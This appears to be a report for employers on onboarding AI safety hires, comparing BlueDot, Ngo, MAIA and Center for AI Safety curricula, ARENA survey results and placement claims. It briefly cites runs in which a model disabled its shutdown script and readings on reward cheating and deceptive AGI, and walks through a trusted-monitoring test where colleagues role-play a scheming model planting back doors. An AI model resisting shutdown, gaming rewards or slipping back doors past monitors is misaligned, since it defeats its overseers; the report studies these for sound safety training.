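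BlueDot Impact published separate discussion plans for March and June 2024. In the March edition, it told facilitators to wait until just before each session to copy the activities, because it often improved them while the course was running. This works well for BlueDot's own groups but makes it hard for an employer to know what each hire has covered. The employer can save a dated list of the readings and a copy of the discussion plans. BlueDot's *AI alignment March 2024 retro* is partly for people who run local versions, and notes like these can help an employer decide whether to switch to a newer edition.

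The employer can then write a short supplement covering what its team uses but the fixed version leaves out. The engineer's supplement could take one day, with two hours on a recent paper about models that recognise when someone is testing them, three hours reading transcripts from one of the team's own evals, and three hours building a small eval with the team's coding agent. If a mentor joins her for two of those hours, the day costs $900 at the rates assumed earlier. A team that works on AI control would have needed a longer supplement for most of the past three years.

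One named person should own the supplement and check it every three months. At six hours per check, this would take 24 of the 40 mentor hours a year allowed earlier for choosing and adapting borrowed material. The owner should remove something whenever they add something, or the one-day supplement will soon take a week. When ARENA publishes exercises on a topic, the owner can test them and, if they are good enough, use them instead of the employer's own.

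## Whose view of the alignment problem new hires learn

Courses pass on a view of the alignment problem through the threats they put first, the terms they define, the authors they assign and the positions they leave out. A new hire who knows only one account of a danger may take it for settled fact. This makes it harder for an employer to notice what a reading list has taught the hire to worry about than to notice that a reading is old, which its date shows.

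Definitions are the easiest of these to overlook. Ngo, in *AGI Safety Fundamentals alignment curriculum*, quotes the researcher Paul Christiano, who calls an AI aligned with an operator if it is trying to do what the operator wants. That definition involves one AI and one operator, so whose wishes count when people disagree comes up only as a follow-up question. Ngo also tends to avoid the word "accident", because he thinks deliberate misbehaviour is quite different from an ordinary accident. The Center for AI Safety uses the word freely. Its *AI Safety, Ethics and Society Course* (2024) covers accidents as one of the main risks and draws on safety engineering, which other industries use to stop complicated systems failing.

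Looking at the 40 runs in which the model disabled the shutdown script, someone trained on Ngo's terms might ask what the model was trying to do, and would probably change the training or the instructions. Someone trained on the Center's terms might ask why one bad decision by a model was enough to disable the script, and would add another safeguard.

### Four reading lists

BlueDot's Technical AI Safety course starts with what success might look like. Participants then read six pieces on why building AI safely is hard, covering specification gaming (satisfying the letter of an instruction but not its purpose), recent models that cheat to earn rewards, and the risks of many AI systems interacting. The essays about AI defeating humanity are optional. So the first threat participants study is one that people can already observe on a small scale, and the course doesn't reach coups and pandemics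 until Unit 5.

Ngo's curriculum put AGI first. In the second week, participants read Nick Bostrom's argument for instrumental convergence, the idea that almost any goal gives an AGI reasons to protect itself and gather resources. They also read three sections of *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022), which argues that AGIs trained like today's most capable models could learn to deceive people for higher reward. Much depends on instrumental convergence, which is open to challenge. A reader could accept that some power is useful for most goals but doubt that most goals make it worth trying to take over the world.

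MAIA, the group at MIT, spends two weeks on how training produces misaligned models before it turns to large-scale harm. One core reading in *Week 4* is the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, a single sentence with a long list of signatories. It shows that many experts are worried but doesn't explain why. The week ends with a scenario of how things might go wrong over the next few years. Such a scenario helps people remember how several risks fit together, but it can make one sequence of events seem more likely than it is. By the end of the week, participants should be able to explain instrumental convergence and why it is central to concerns about advanced AI, but MAIA doesn't ask them to judge whether it is true.

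The Center for AI Safety's course covers the widest range of threats. It includes loss of control, malicious use, accidents and enfeeblement, in which people depend on AI and lose the ability to manage without it. The accompanying textbook, *Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics, and Society*, adds the erosion of safety standards as companies or countries compete.

The table compares the four. Its third column counts research done for Anthropic, Google or OpenAI, but not the researchers' personal essays or papers written jointly by many institutions. Some cases are debatable, so a difference of one or two readings means little.

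| Course | Main threat model | Core readings from frontier labs | Sceptics of catastrophic risk in their own words |
|---|---|---|---|
| BlueDot's Technical AI Safety (2026) | A model pursues what its training rewarded, not what its designers meant | 8 of 39, leaving out the hour on one company's tests | None of the 39 |
| Ngo's alignment curriculum (2022) | An AGI with unintended goals seeks power | 14 of 35 | None of the 35 |
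| MIT's AI Safety Fundamentals (2026) | Misaligned goals first, then misuse and gradual loss of human influence | 3 of 13 in weeks 3 to 5 | None of the 13 |
| Center for AI Safety's course (2024) | Malicious use, accidents, competition and loss of control side by side | Not comparable, since the main text is one textbook | In summary at most |

Ngo relied on labs mostly for readings on proposed solutions. In the three weeks on learning from humans, decomposing tasks and interpretability, 12 of the 16 core readings came from labs. The share was also high in MAIA's *Week 3*, where Anthropic published three of the four core readings, one of them with Redwood Research. BlueDot's share is lower, partly because its staff have written their own explanations of similar research. It rises to 11 of 42 for participants who choose Anthropic in Unit 3, because BlueDot then adds three Anthropic documents.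 Before that, all participants look at AI Lab Watch, an outside assessment of the companies' safety practices.

Labs can run experiments on models nobody else has access to, which is a good reason to assign so much of their research. But a lab's researchers are unlikely to argue that their employer should stop building those models, and none of BlueDot's 39 readings seems to make that argument. MAIA recommends, but doesn't require, an essay by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute that does.

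### Disagreement about remedies and about the danger

The courses contain plenty of disagreement, mostly about methods. BlueDot Impact makes *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* one of four main readings on how AI models think, and four of the five optional readings also question mechanistic interpretability. By the end of MAIA's *Week 6*, participants should be able to give the strongest case both for and against relying on interpretability to detect deceptive AI. New hires therefore get much more practice arguing about whether a method will catch a deceptive model than about whether deceptive models will be a serious danger.

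Ngo invited learners to doubt the premises, but they had to supply the doubts themselves. He asked them for the most plausible ways the prediction of AGI could turn out false, and suggested that a final project could examine the case for working on alignment at all. In one exercise he mentioned critics who use "no free lunch" theorems, which concern performance across all possible problems, to argue that general intelligence is a meaningless idea. He then gave the reply that only problems that could plausibly arise in our universe matter, and asked learners, who never read the critics, to find three points in support of it.

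Other courses show that it is easy to assign a sceptic. Chooi, Siwek and Wang describe a Harvard class on AI safety whose first readings paired Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor's essay on AI as a "normal technology", comparable to electricity or the internet, with a contrasting view. An alignment fellowship at Columbia University assigned the same essay in its final week. In *CAIAC Papers Week 8* (2025), a participant summarises the essay carefully but calls it a contrarian view that challenges the dominant narratives in the AI safety community. It would be hard to see it any other way after seven weeks of readings, whereas the Harvard students read it before they had heard what the dominant narratives were.

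This may not matter much for an engineer on an evals team, because her employer has already decided that the danger is worth testing for. It matters more for someone who briefs officials, some of whom will have read Narayanan and Kapoor and found them convincing.

### Who chooses the readings

Ngo, who compiled the original alignment curriculum, worked at OpenAI when he wrote the 2022 paper. He assigned his own work four times among the 35 core readings, and Christiano is a named author of six more. Together they account for over a quarter of the list. This is understandable because the field was small at the time, but a newcomer could easily mistake the views of a few colleagues for a consensus.

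The course also began in the effective altruism community, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. BlueDot spun out of a local group, Effective Altruism Cambridge, according to *AI Safety Summary (Q1 2023 Cohort)*. Specialists on BlueDot's staff now look after the technical course, and BlueDot consulted more than 50 experts before the 2025 rebuild. That is a much wider group than one author, though people who already work on catastrophic risk are the obvious experts to ask.

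New courses also reuse choices made in earlier ones. TAISI, a group in Toronto, describes its fellowship's curriculum as "(almost) a copy" of BlueDot's alignment course. The first core reading in MAIA's *Week 5* is BlueDot's introduction to scalable oversight. In the comments on *How educational courses help build fields*, someone planning a course on agent foundations (mathematical theories of what an agent is) was advised to interview three to five experts. They liked the idea but wanted to write a draft first, and thought they could "lift heavily" from earlier versions of Ngo's and BlueDot's courses.

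Coefficient Giving funds ARENA and is BlueDot's largest known donor. It was called Open Philanthropy until recently, as GiveWell explains, and supported BlueDot under that name in July 2023. Open Philanthropy's *BlueDot Impact general support* (2024) records a second grant of about $5 million over two years. The foundation Good Ventures lists a third, of $25.6 million over three years. BlueDot says it raised $5 million in 2024 and $25 million in 2025, so Coefficient Giving probably provided nearly all of its new money in those years. The two larger grants make up 43% of the $71 million BlueDot has raised. BlueDot doesn't name the donors behind the rest.

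The same funder has made grants to several places where graduates work, including Redwood Research, the Center for AI Safety, 80,000 Hours and MATS, and it employs some graduates. The large AI companies and UK AISI don't depend on its money. Holden Karnofsky, one of the funder's founders, wrote a core reading for the first week of Ngo's curriculum, and Ajeya Cotra wrote one of BlueDot's six opening readings while she worked for the funder.

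None of this shows that the funder picks the readings. The two grants whose terms are public were for general support, which leaves BlueDot free to decide what to teach. The funder's influence is more likely indirect. Both grants came from a programme on global catastrophic risks, and an organisation that taught people to doubt such risks would probably have had trouble getting either grant.

### The charge of narrowness

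Detailed published criticism of these reading lists is hard to find. The closest comes from the Center for AI Safety, which says its course differs from others by covering more than loss of control and misalignment, and by connecting AI safety to established research on organisations, complex systems and competition. This implies that other courses treat AI safety as a new subject with one main problem. That criticism was fair to Ngo's curriculum, which covered governance, careers and agent foundations together in one of its seven weeks. It is less fair to BlueDot's current course, where Unit 5 covers a wider set of threats, although the course still includes little safety engineering.

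Another worry is that new hires may all learn the same views. BlueDot calls its courses "the main entry point into the AI safety field", and other groups copy them. If a popular reading is wrong about something, a team that hires mostly graduates of these courses may have nobody who notices. MATS seems to have had a similar concern, as it supplemented the alignment course with readings and discussions intended partly to help its scholars find blind spots and biases in their research strategy.

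BlueDot can reasonably point to its promise that expert facilitators will challenge participants' assumptions. Its *Resources* page sent learners to the Center's director, Dan Hendrycks, for an approach to safety that starts from machine learning. An older advanced course opened with Eliezer Yudkowsky's very pessimistic *AGI ruin* and Christiano's response to it, which is a good way to teach a dispute. *Unit 6* of the earlier alignment course paired a list of reasons why interpretability might help with an essay attacking almost all of them. That essay is now optional, but another critique has replaced it in the main readings.

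These examples answer the charge well on methods but less well on the danger itself. Yudkowsky and Christiano disagree about how likely and how avoidable an AI catastrophe is, but both think one could happen. Adding one good sceptical essay to the first unit would take an hour or two and remove much of the objection.

### What people gain from a shared framing

A common framing also prevents a lot of confusion. In AI control research, a control evaluation checks whether safeguards hold when the model is actively trying to get round them, but a newcomer who takes "control" in its ordinary sense might think it checks whether users can steer the model. If an engineer, her manager and a visitor from another organisation have all studied the same introduction, they can discuss the results without first defining the term. This is presumably why AI Safety Fundamentals offered its alignment course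 to people who manage or support researchers as well as to future researchers.

A shared overview of the field also helps new hires understand their own employer. Ngo assigned one by Christiano that sorts research by the problem it tries to solve, then used its categories in later weeks. Learning from human ratings comes under "learn from teacher", and having two AI systems debate in front of a human judge comes under "build a better teacher". Someone who joins a team working on debate can then see that their colleagues do more than collect ratings because they are trying to help people judge answers that are too difficult to rate unaided. The new hire can also see which problems the team has left to others, such as what to do if the judge fails anyway.

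People can share this vocabulary without agreeing about which threat is worst or which remedy will work, so an employer can keep the terms and the overview of the problem while changing the emphasis.

### A team with a different emphasis

If the engineer had joined an AI control team instead of an evals team, the team's main assumption would have been that a model may be scheming. BlueDot Impact's outline covers control and filtering together in one 50-minute part, out of roughly 13 hours of preparation in the first five units. That is too little for someone who will work on control every day.

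Redwood Research, which published the first prominent paper on control, has its own *AI Futurism Reading List*. The core of the list takes four weeks, at under eight hours a week, and covers topics Redwood considers important in general or relevant to its own work. It begins with how soon and how suddenly AI might become very powerful, which matters to a control team because its methods may stop working once models are far more capable than the people checking them. Redwood encourages readers to ask whether they agree with the readings and how well the predictions in them have held up.

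The engineer's team could combine parts of the two. It would keep BlueDot's opening readings, the parts on human feedback, other safety techniques and evals, the short introduction to interpretability, and all of Unit 5, which together take a little over nine hours. Dropping the parts on training data and on one company's tests, and most of the practical part on interpretability, would save about three and a half hours. The team would keep one reading from the practical part, on monitoring the reasoning a model writes out before it answers, because control teams rely on this.

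She could use the time saved to read the two Redwood papers on control that MAIA assigns and the essay by Narayanan and Kapoor. Redwood's first week on timelines would take extra time. The team would also add a discussion with a senior colleague who doesn't share its main assumption.

Before that discussion, she runs a small test of trusted monitoring. A weaker, trusted model scores each piece of a stronger model's work for suspiciousness, and people check the pieces with the highest scores. Suppose the stronger model writes 1,000 pieces of code and the staff have time to check 20. In each of 100 attempts, colleagues act as a scheming model and hide a back door in one piece. The monitor ranks that piece among the 20 most suspicious in 70 of the attempts. Checking 20 pieces at random would have caught it about twice. She concludes that the monitor works fairly well.

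Her senior colleague thinks current models rarely scheme and far more often make mistakes. He asks how many ordinary security flaws the monitor found. She goes back and finds ten accidental flaws in the 1,000 pieces. The monitor had put only two of them in the top 20, because its instructions were to look for signs of concealment. If he is right about the models, the team's monitor works well against scheming but poorly against accidental flaws, which are more common.

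She answers with the best argument from her reading, which is that nobody can yet reliably check a model's intentions, so the team assumes the worst and its safety claim doesn't depend on knowing them. He accepts that, but points out that it justifies testing this way and isn't evidence that models scheme. He adds that the 70% depends on how well her colleagues hide back doors, and that a cleverer attacker might get past the monitor more often.

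After the discussion, she knows that the team assumes models scheme, why it does, and what would count against relying on her result. From the readings alone, she might have learned that models do scheme and that monitoring catches most of it. She reports the accidental flaws separately and suggests reserving five of the 20 checks for them. An hour of her colleague's time costs $150 at the rate assumed earlier, which is a small expense for a better test.

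The discussion could also lead a new hire to adopt the senior person's opinion, swapping one borrowed view for another. To avoid this, she should write down what she thinks the result shows, and how confident she is, before they meet. Asking for her own view may also make her more likely to stay, since new staff at the outsourcing company Wipro stayed longer when their induction focused on their individual strengths. A small team where everyone agrees could invite a critic from another organisation or have a member argue the other side, though someone who holds the opposing view will usually argue it better.

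## What participants report and where they go afterwards

People who finish ARENA say they learned a great deal. ARENA also asks participants how long they would have taken to learn the same things on their own, which an employer needs to know when deciding whether to send a new hire. The employer also needs to know whether the new hire does the job better afterwards, but neither ARENA nor BlueDot seems to have published anything on that.

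### ARENA's surveys before and after

ARENA asks participants to rate their skill in each subject from 1 (complete beginner) to 10 (complete expert), before the first day and again on the last. The table shows the average scores at the start and end of four editions.

| Edition | People | Interpretability | Reinforcement learning | Evals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fifth (April–May 2025) | 28 | 3.4 to 6.1 | 3.2 to 6.4 | 3.9 to 7.5 |
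| Sixth (September–October 2025) | 27 | 3.7 to 6.1 | 3.2 to 5.8 | 4.2 to 7.0 |
| Seventh (January–February 2026) | 29 | 3.7 to 7.0 | 4.0 to 7.0 | 4.5 to 7.9 |
| Eighth (May–June 2026) | 26 | 3.7 to 6.4 | 3.0 to 6.0 | 3.7 to 7.3 |

A few of these numbers are slightly uncertain. ARENA gives the eighth edition's final interpretability score as 6.4 in one place and 6.3 in another. It also gives two sets of starting scores for the sixth edition. The lower set is identical to the fifth edition's, so it is probably left over from the earlier report.

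Evals had the largest gain in every edition, between 2.8 and 3.6 points. Most scores for particular tasks rose by more. In the eighth edition, confidence rose from 5.0 to 8.1 for designing an eval, from 4.5 to 8.3 for building an agent from a language model, and from 3.3 to 7.9 for building a deep Q-learning agent. These answers are probably more reliable than the general ones, because it is easier to know whether you can build a certain kind of agent than how good you are at reinforcement learning.

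ARENA also asked participants to name the most valuable thing they had gained. In the eighth edition, 18 of the 39 things they mentioned were machine learning skills and knowledge, and 12 were personal connections. In the sixth, 14 of the 46 were connections, 13 were confidence and 11 were skills. An employer benefits from a hire's skills and confidence, but someone who already has a job needs new contacts less.

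### How long the material would take alone

On the last day, ARENA asks participants how long it would have taken them to learn each week's material to the same standard alone. According to ARENA's account of the fourth edition, in 2024, participants picked from a list of answers and were to assume that they had ARENA's materials but no lectures, teaching assistants or programming partner. If later editions kept that wording, the answers compare attending the course in London with doing the free exercises alone, which is the same choice an employer has.

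| Edition | Fundamentals | Transformers and interpretability | Reinforcement learning | Evals | Total weeks alone | Implied saving in weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fifth | 2.2 | 3.1 | 2.7 | 1.3 | 9.3 | 5.3 |
| Sixth | 2.5 | 3.5 | 3.3 | 1.5 | 10.8 | 6.8 |
| Seventh | 1.6 | 3.2 | 3.0 | 1.6 | 9.4 | 5.4 |
| Eighth | 2.6 | 2.4 | 3.3 | 1.3 | 9.6 | 5.6 |

The time saved is the total minus the four weeks ARENA spends teaching. Neither figure includes the project week, which the estimates don't cover. At the $75 an hour assumed earlier, 5.6 weeks of a new hire's time is worth $16,800, which would make ARENA a very good deal for someone who needs all four subjects.

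Most new hires don't need all four subjects. In the eighth edition, reinforcement learning accounts for 2.3 weeks of the saving, fundamentals for 1.6, interpretability for 1.4 and evals for 0.3. For the engineer on the evals team, the saving is a day and a half of work, or $900. The seventh edition's figure for evals is 0.6 weeks, which is still only three days.

She can't attend only the evals week, so going to London would take four weeks, or $12,000 of paid time. If she worked through the evals chapter at her desk in 1.3 weeks, it would cost $3,900. The other weeks in London would teach her things she might use later, but an employer that only wants her to learn evals should give her the exercises. An employer that trains models has a better case for sending people, because participants think they would need more than three weeks to learn the reinforcement learning material on their own.

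Participants report their biggest gains in the evals week, but think they could have learned the same material almost as quickly without ARENA's teaching. After the fifth edition, ARENA said this was the part participants felt most able to get through by themselves, and listed it as something to improve. The exercises may be easier to do alone because much of the work, such as calling a model and writing code around it, resembles ordinary software engineering.

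The estimates also suggest that the earlier cost example was a little optimistic. It assumed that a newly hired engineer would spend 40 hours on selected ARENA exercises, but the evals chapter alone takes an estimated 1.3 weeks, or 52 hours. The engineer would have to skip part of the chapter or spend another day and a half on it.

These are averages of a few dozen guesses, so small differences between editions mean little. If one of the 26 people in the eighth edition had answered eight weeks instead of two, the average would have risen by 0.23. The interpretability estimate fell further, from 3.2 weeks to 2.4, possibly because several people reported getting through only about half of the material and so were estimating how long it would take to learn less alone. Better coding assistants are an unlikely explanation, because they should also have lowered the estimates for fundamentals and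 reinforcement learning, and both rose.

The guesses could also be biased. People often underestimate how long a project will take them, which would make the true saving larger than the table shows. But participants make these guesses at the end of a five-week course they mostly enjoyed (average rating 8.8 out of 10), and might overstate the saving out of generosity to the organisers.

### Structure and motivation

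One participant in the eighth edition told ARENA that the main benefit was that the programme "provided the structure and motivation for it to actually happen", rather than that they learned faster. Another doubted they would have learned even a tenth of the material alone, and someone in the fifth edition had tried studying it at home and was losing momentum after a week. TARA's participants seem to have felt the same, putting their chance of finishing alone at 42% on average.

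For someone studying in their spare time, this matters more than the estimate that the material takes 9.6 weeks to learn alone, because they might give up long before then.

A salaried hire is in a different position because she has a manager and a job that depends on what she learns. If her employer gives her seven working days for the evals chapter and asks her to present an eval at the end, she has most of the structure that ARENA would have given her. ARENA could then add only speed, and it adds very little of that for evals.

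The employer has to keep those seven days free of other work. If a colleague needs help with a real eval while a new hire is halfway through an exercise, she will probably help and may never go back to the exercise. She would also have no programming partner and no teaching assistants, whom participants praised warmly. An hour a day with a mentor would cost $1,050 over the seven days, and two hires who start together could work as a pair.

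### BlueDot's completion and placement figures

BlueDot Impact has mostly published survey results about its teaching, such as the 2024 reading scores. Half the participants in the June 2024 course completed a project, but BlueDot doesn't say on its About page how many of the 10,000 people it has trained finished their courses.

*2022 AI alignment course impact* (2024) is BlueDot Impact's most detailed account of what happened to participants. It covers the 2022 alignment course, which accepted 342 people at a cost of roughly £440 each. BlueDot staff judged from the application forms that 18 of them were already working on AI safety. Staff then checked participants' LinkedIn profiles, websites and blog posts, and sent out a survey in January 2024. By their count, 123 people were by then working on AI safety roughly full-time, or 36% of those accepted (BlueDot gives 37%).

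Of the 105 newcomers, 85 already wanted to work in AI safety when they applied. BlueDot says the course helped them find good roles sooner and do more in them. The other 20 had shown no interest in such a career, and staff believe most would not be in the field without the course. By BlueDot's estimate, then, at most 6% of the people it accepted entered the field because of the course.

BlueDot rightly counted everyone it had accepted, including people who may never have come to a session. But it had no reliable record of attendance in 2022, so it couldn't check whether people who did the whole course were more likely to enter the field than people who dropped out early. Even that comparison would have been imperfect, since the keenest people are the most likely to finish. ChatGPT was also released during this period and made many more people interested in AI safety, so some of the 20 might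 have changed their plans without the course.

BlueDot Impact's current claim, published on its home page in November 2026, is that 25% of its graduates "land impactful roles within six months of completing a course". This is much harder to check because BlueDot didn't define an impactful role, give the number of graduates or explain how it got the figure. Thomas-Walters (2026) made the same criticism in *Do AI safety talent programmes work?* after auditing 17 programmes, including BlueDot and ARENA.

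If the 25% applied to all 10,000 people BlueDot has trained, it would mean 2,500 roles. On its course page, BlueDot mentions only hundreds of alumni working on making AI go well. So the percentage probably describes a smaller group, such as recent graduates or survey respondents, or includes roles outside AI safety.

A course's placement rate can vary a great deal depending on which group it is calculated from. Suppose 1,000 people start a course, 600 finish it, 300 answer a survey six months later and 75 of them have found relevant jobs. The placement rate is 25% of those who answered, 12.5% of those who finished and 7.5% of those who started. People who found jobs may also be more likely to answer the survey.

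Other educators have dealt with this. Generation's *Why Our Job Placement Numbers Just Went Down a Bit* explains that the job-training nonprofit used to leave out graduates it couldn't reach, as is standard practice, and that its placement rate fell slightly when it changed the formula. Providence College's *Graduate First Destination Outcomes* reports that 98% of graduates were in work or further study, but that the college knew the outcomes of only 192 of 294. If none of the other 102 had found anything, the figure would be about 64%. BlueDot could publish the same two numbers without collecting any new data.

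None of these figures measure how well graduates do their jobs. An employer that has already hired someone doesn't need to know whether a course helps people find work.

### Where ARENA's participants go

ARENA is more open about its numbers, but it collects them on the last day of the course. In the eighth edition, six participants already had jobs and six others were in hiring processes, two of them because they had been at ARENA and LISA. Eight more were applying for safety roles, five planned to apply, and one intended to work where AI safety meets biosecurity.

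Earlier editions had similar outcomes. In the sixth, four of the 27 participants had confirmed full-time offers, one had found a part-time role through the programme, and at least two were in hiring processes that began because of it. ARENA reported no confirmed full-time offers at the end of the seventh edition, although four of the 29 participants were in hiring processes. Participants enjoyed the seventh edition most, giving it an average rating of 9.7, so a popular programme doesn't necessarily lead straight to jobs.

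ARENA doesn't seem to have published a count of where its past participants work. In its call for applicants to the seventh edition, it said that alumni had become engineers at Apollo Research, METR and UK AISI, joined further training programmes such as MATS, or started their own organisations. Liza Tennant, who took part in the fifth edition and worked on the emergent misalignment project, was a researcher at Google DeepMind by the time she came back to speak at the sixth. She already had a doctorate in the subject, so it's hard to say how much ARENA contributed.

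A proper count of where ARENA alumni go would not be very difficult, since the last four editions had only 110 participants in total. For *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, Chris Clay went through more than 600 profiles by hand, covering nine fellowships but not ARENA. He found, as a preliminary result, that around 80% of alumni were still working in AI safety.

### Why self-ratings can mislead

A self-rating depends on a person's standard as well as their skill, and a good course changes both. Suppose an engineer rates herself 5 for evals on the first day because she has written plenty of software tests. By the last day she knows about baselines and scaffolding. She rates herself 7, and would now give her earlier self a 3. The survey records a gain of two points, although by her new standard she has gained four.

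Participants in the sixth edition told ARENA that something like this had happened to them. Self-ratings can also overstate a gain. A modest doctoral student might rate herself 3 at the start when her real level was 5, discover that she knew more than she thought, and rate herself 7 at the end. Her recorded gain would be 4 points instead of 2.

In the seventh and eighth editions, ARENA asked participants how accurately they had rated their own skill at the start. In the seventh, roughly equal numbers said they had rated themselves too high, too low or about right. In the eighth, most said about right, a significant minority said too low and only two said too high. Because more people underrated than overrated themselves, the eighth edition's gains may be somewhat overstated. ARENA could get a better measure by asking participants to rate their starting skill again on the last day, when they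 know what the subject involves. Better still, it could give everyone a faulty eval before and after the programme and count how many of the faults they find.

### What a comparison group would add

Even a perfect measure of improvement wouldn't show how much of it the programme caused. According to Thomas-Walters, none of the 17 programmes in the audit had published a comparison with similar people who didn't take part. Only two gave a response rate for the survey behind their claims, and none had chosen its measures of success before a group began.

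The programmes choose people who are likely to do well anyway. Thomas-Walters notes that 30% of MATS alumni say they would have taken part without a stipend, and suggests that people this motivated would often have found their way into research on their own. ARENA pays no stipend, so everyone who attends is willing to go without one. Most participants in its eighth edition also had, or were studying for, a master's or doctorate. They would surely have learned something useful in those five weeks even without the course.

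Thomas-Walters proposes comparing applicants who narrowly got in with those who narrowly missed out. A programme would take the scores from an old application round, pick the people just above and below the cut-off, and look up who was working full-time on AI safety 18 months after the decision. Much of this employment information is public, so the rejected applicants wouldn't have to answer a survey, but the programme would need their consent or another legal basis for using their data.

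The comparison is fair only if people near the cut-off are about equally able. Thomas-Walters cites a senior researcher's ratings of 60 junior researchers as some evidence for this. The two who turned out strongest had at first seemed "somewhat above average" and "below average".

One edition of ARENA would be too small for a reliable comparison between participants and applicants who narrowly missed a place. Suppose 50% of 30 participants and 30% of 30 near-misses were working in the field after 18 months. The 20-point difference would be only 1.6 times its standard error, so it could easily be chance. With 120 people in each group, or about four editions, the same difference would be 3.2 times its standard error. Rejected applicants can also use ARENA's exercises for free or get in on a later attempt, so the study would measure the value of a place in London rather than of the material.

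Someone who has helped run the training programme ML4Good objected that this design compares only borderline participants, when the best three often matter more than all the others combined. When another commenter raised a similar concern, Thomas-Walters answered that the best people are also the most likely to have succeeded without the programme. Both points seem right. A new hire has already convinced an employer, so she may resemble the best participants more than the borderline ones. The study would also measure whether people enter the field, which she has already done. It would therefore be much more useful to the programmes' funders than to her employer.

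### A supervisor's rating at three months

An employer would learn more by waiting three months and asking the hire's supervisor about her work. By then the supervisor has watched her run an existing eval, interpret transcripts and probably design something of her own. The supervisor could record how much help the hire needed with each task, on a scale from "someone else had to do it" to "she did it alone". Those ratings would be easier to compare between hires than scores out of ten.

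A supervisor's report could show a gap that the engineer couldn't see herself. Suppose she leaves ARENA rating her ability to design an eval at 8, and three months later her supervisor reports that she has designed two without baselines and that a colleague had to redo both. Her rating was honest, because she could do everything ARENA had asked of her. The employer now knows to spend an hour on baselines with the next hire.

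A rating at three months can also show which skills an evals hire hasn't used. If she hasn't trained any models since she arrived, the employer hasn't yet benefited from her confidence in reinforcement learning, whether or not it was justified. The employer can drop the reinforcement learning chapter for the next evals hire.

The supervisor should also record how many hours she spent teaching the hire things the courses were supposed to cover, since no survey of participants could provide this number. The earlier cost example assumed five hours of a mentor's time for each hire who takes outside courses, at $150 an hour. If the real number is 15, the outside route costs $1,500 more per hire than estimated, and writing or borrowing a course looks better.

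Supervisors have biases too. A supervisor who recommended the course may want it to have worked, and some rate more generously than others. An employer could reduce the first problem by having a colleague assess one of the hire's evals without knowing who wrote it or who had taken which course. The employer would also have to compare people in similar jobs who started with similar experience, or the ratings would mostly reflect who was better to begin with.

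Few employers hire enough people to compare those who took a course with those who didn't. With ten hires in each group, and ratings out of ten that typically vary by 1.5 points from person to person, the group averages would have to differ by about 1.3 points to stand out from chance. ARENA could collect ratings across employers by asking participants who already have jobs, of whom there were six in the eighth edition and several in the fifth, for permission to contact their managers. A dozen ratings would show which exercises people had used by their third month, but wouldn't settle whether ARENA makes people better at their jobs.

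## Evidence from experiments and other workplaces

No controlled study seems to have compared new AI safety hires who took an outside course with similar hires who didn't. The closest evidence comes from a small trial inside BlueDot's alignment course and from experiments at a government agency, a sales firm and a call centre. These workplaces have little in common with an alignment team, but the experiments test some of the questions an employer faces, such as how much of a senior colleague's time training can save.

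### A trial of feedback on projects

Participants in BlueDot's June 2024 alignment course finished with a five-week project of their own. BlueDot's staff wanted to know whether commenting on project proposals was worth the effort, and they had time to review only about half of the proposals. According to BlueDot Impact's *Is proposal feedback helpful?*, they commented on 41 randomly chosen proposals, suggesting ways to narrow each project or make it more novel or useful, and left 40 without comments. All participants still got feedback from their group and its facilitator. Judges then scored the finished projects from 1 to 5 on three criteria, giving research quality double weight.

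| | With staff feedback | Without staff feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Proposals | 41 | 40 |
| Projects submitted | 78% | 85% |
| Rated high quality | 49% | 60% |
| Communication | 3.5 | 3.2 |
| Relevance | 3.1 | 3.1 |
| Research quality | 2.9 | 3.2 |
| Total out of 20 | 12.5 | 12.7 |

None of the differences was statistically significant. BlueDot concluded that it should stop giving this feedback or change it substantially. That is reasonable for a small team, but 81 proposals are too few to show that the feedback was useless. The share of high-quality projects was 11 percentage points lower with feedback, with a margin of error of more than 20 points, so feedback could have raised the share by about ten points.

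BlueDot suggests that its staff commented mostly on ideas, while the success of beginners' projects depends on execution. BlueDot hasn't tested this explanation, but participants in the same course told Jones that they often had problems with implementation and wanted more help with research engineering. A mentor with one spare hour might therefore do better to save it for helping the engineer when her scorer breaks than to spend it improving her plan. The comparison is loose because a mentor sees a new hire every day, while BlueDot's staff commented once, from a distance.

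The trial required almost nothing extra from BlueDot, because it could not have reviewed every proposal. Other changes to the same course are harder to judge. Attendance held up better during the project phase than in the previous round. Jones suspects, but is not sure, that keeping people in the same group, giving them templates and asking them to set goals helped. BlueDot made these changes together, without a comparison group, so it can't tell which of them worked.

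BlueDot Impact hasn't run a trial of its paired teaching exercise either, in which two participants teach each other a case. Its *Teach-swap-explain* recommends the exercise because participants consistently rate it highly and because it fits general findings about learning. For example, people remember more of what they have to explain, and seven minutes leaves time for only three or four points. These are good reasons to expect the exercise to work, but a high rating may only mean that people enjoyed it. BlueDot could test it by having half its groups hold an ordinary discussion instead, then asking everyone to analyse an unfamiliar case a week later.

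BlueDot Impact's *Context Week* describes a four-day residential "experiment" in Berkeley in 2026 with 24 participants. BlueDot tried out a format that included debates with assigned positions, and the write-up doesn't mention a comparison group.

### Training that frees senior staff

Better evidence that training saves senior people's time comes from a Colombian government agency. In 2018 it could afford to train only 63 of its 526 frontline workers, so it chose them by lottery. They received 120 hours of teaching over 16 weeks, mostly on legal analysis, written communication and topics specific to their division. In *Training, Communications Patterns, and Spillovers Inside Organizations*, Espinosa and Stanton (2022) compared how well employees met their weekly goals before and after the programme. An independent group set and scored these goals. The trained workers' average rose from 71.9%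 to 78.5%, while the untrained workers' average went from 72.6% to 72.1%.

The agency's managers had their own goals, which didn't depend on frontline workers' performance. Their average goal achievement rose from 70.8% to 73.0%, and the managers who had exchanged the most email with trained workers before the programme improved the most. Trained workers sent their managers far fewer emails afterwards. Espinosa and Stanton attribute either about one percentage point of the managers' gain or all of it to the training, depending on how they measure a manager's links with trained workers. Using the lower figure, they estimate that managers' extra work made up about 45% of the programme's total benefit. This estimate is less certain than the results for trained workers because it relies on a model of how much each group's work is worth to the agency.

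An employer choosing between courses should therefore count the interruptions a course prevents later, which the earlier cost comparison left out. Suppose the engineer would normally ask her mentor six questions a week, each taking 15 minutes to answer, and a course halves that number. Over six months, the mentor would save about 20 hours, worth nearly $3,000 at the rate assumed earlier. An outside course or an in-house one could have this effect, and the Colombian experiment doesn't compare the two.

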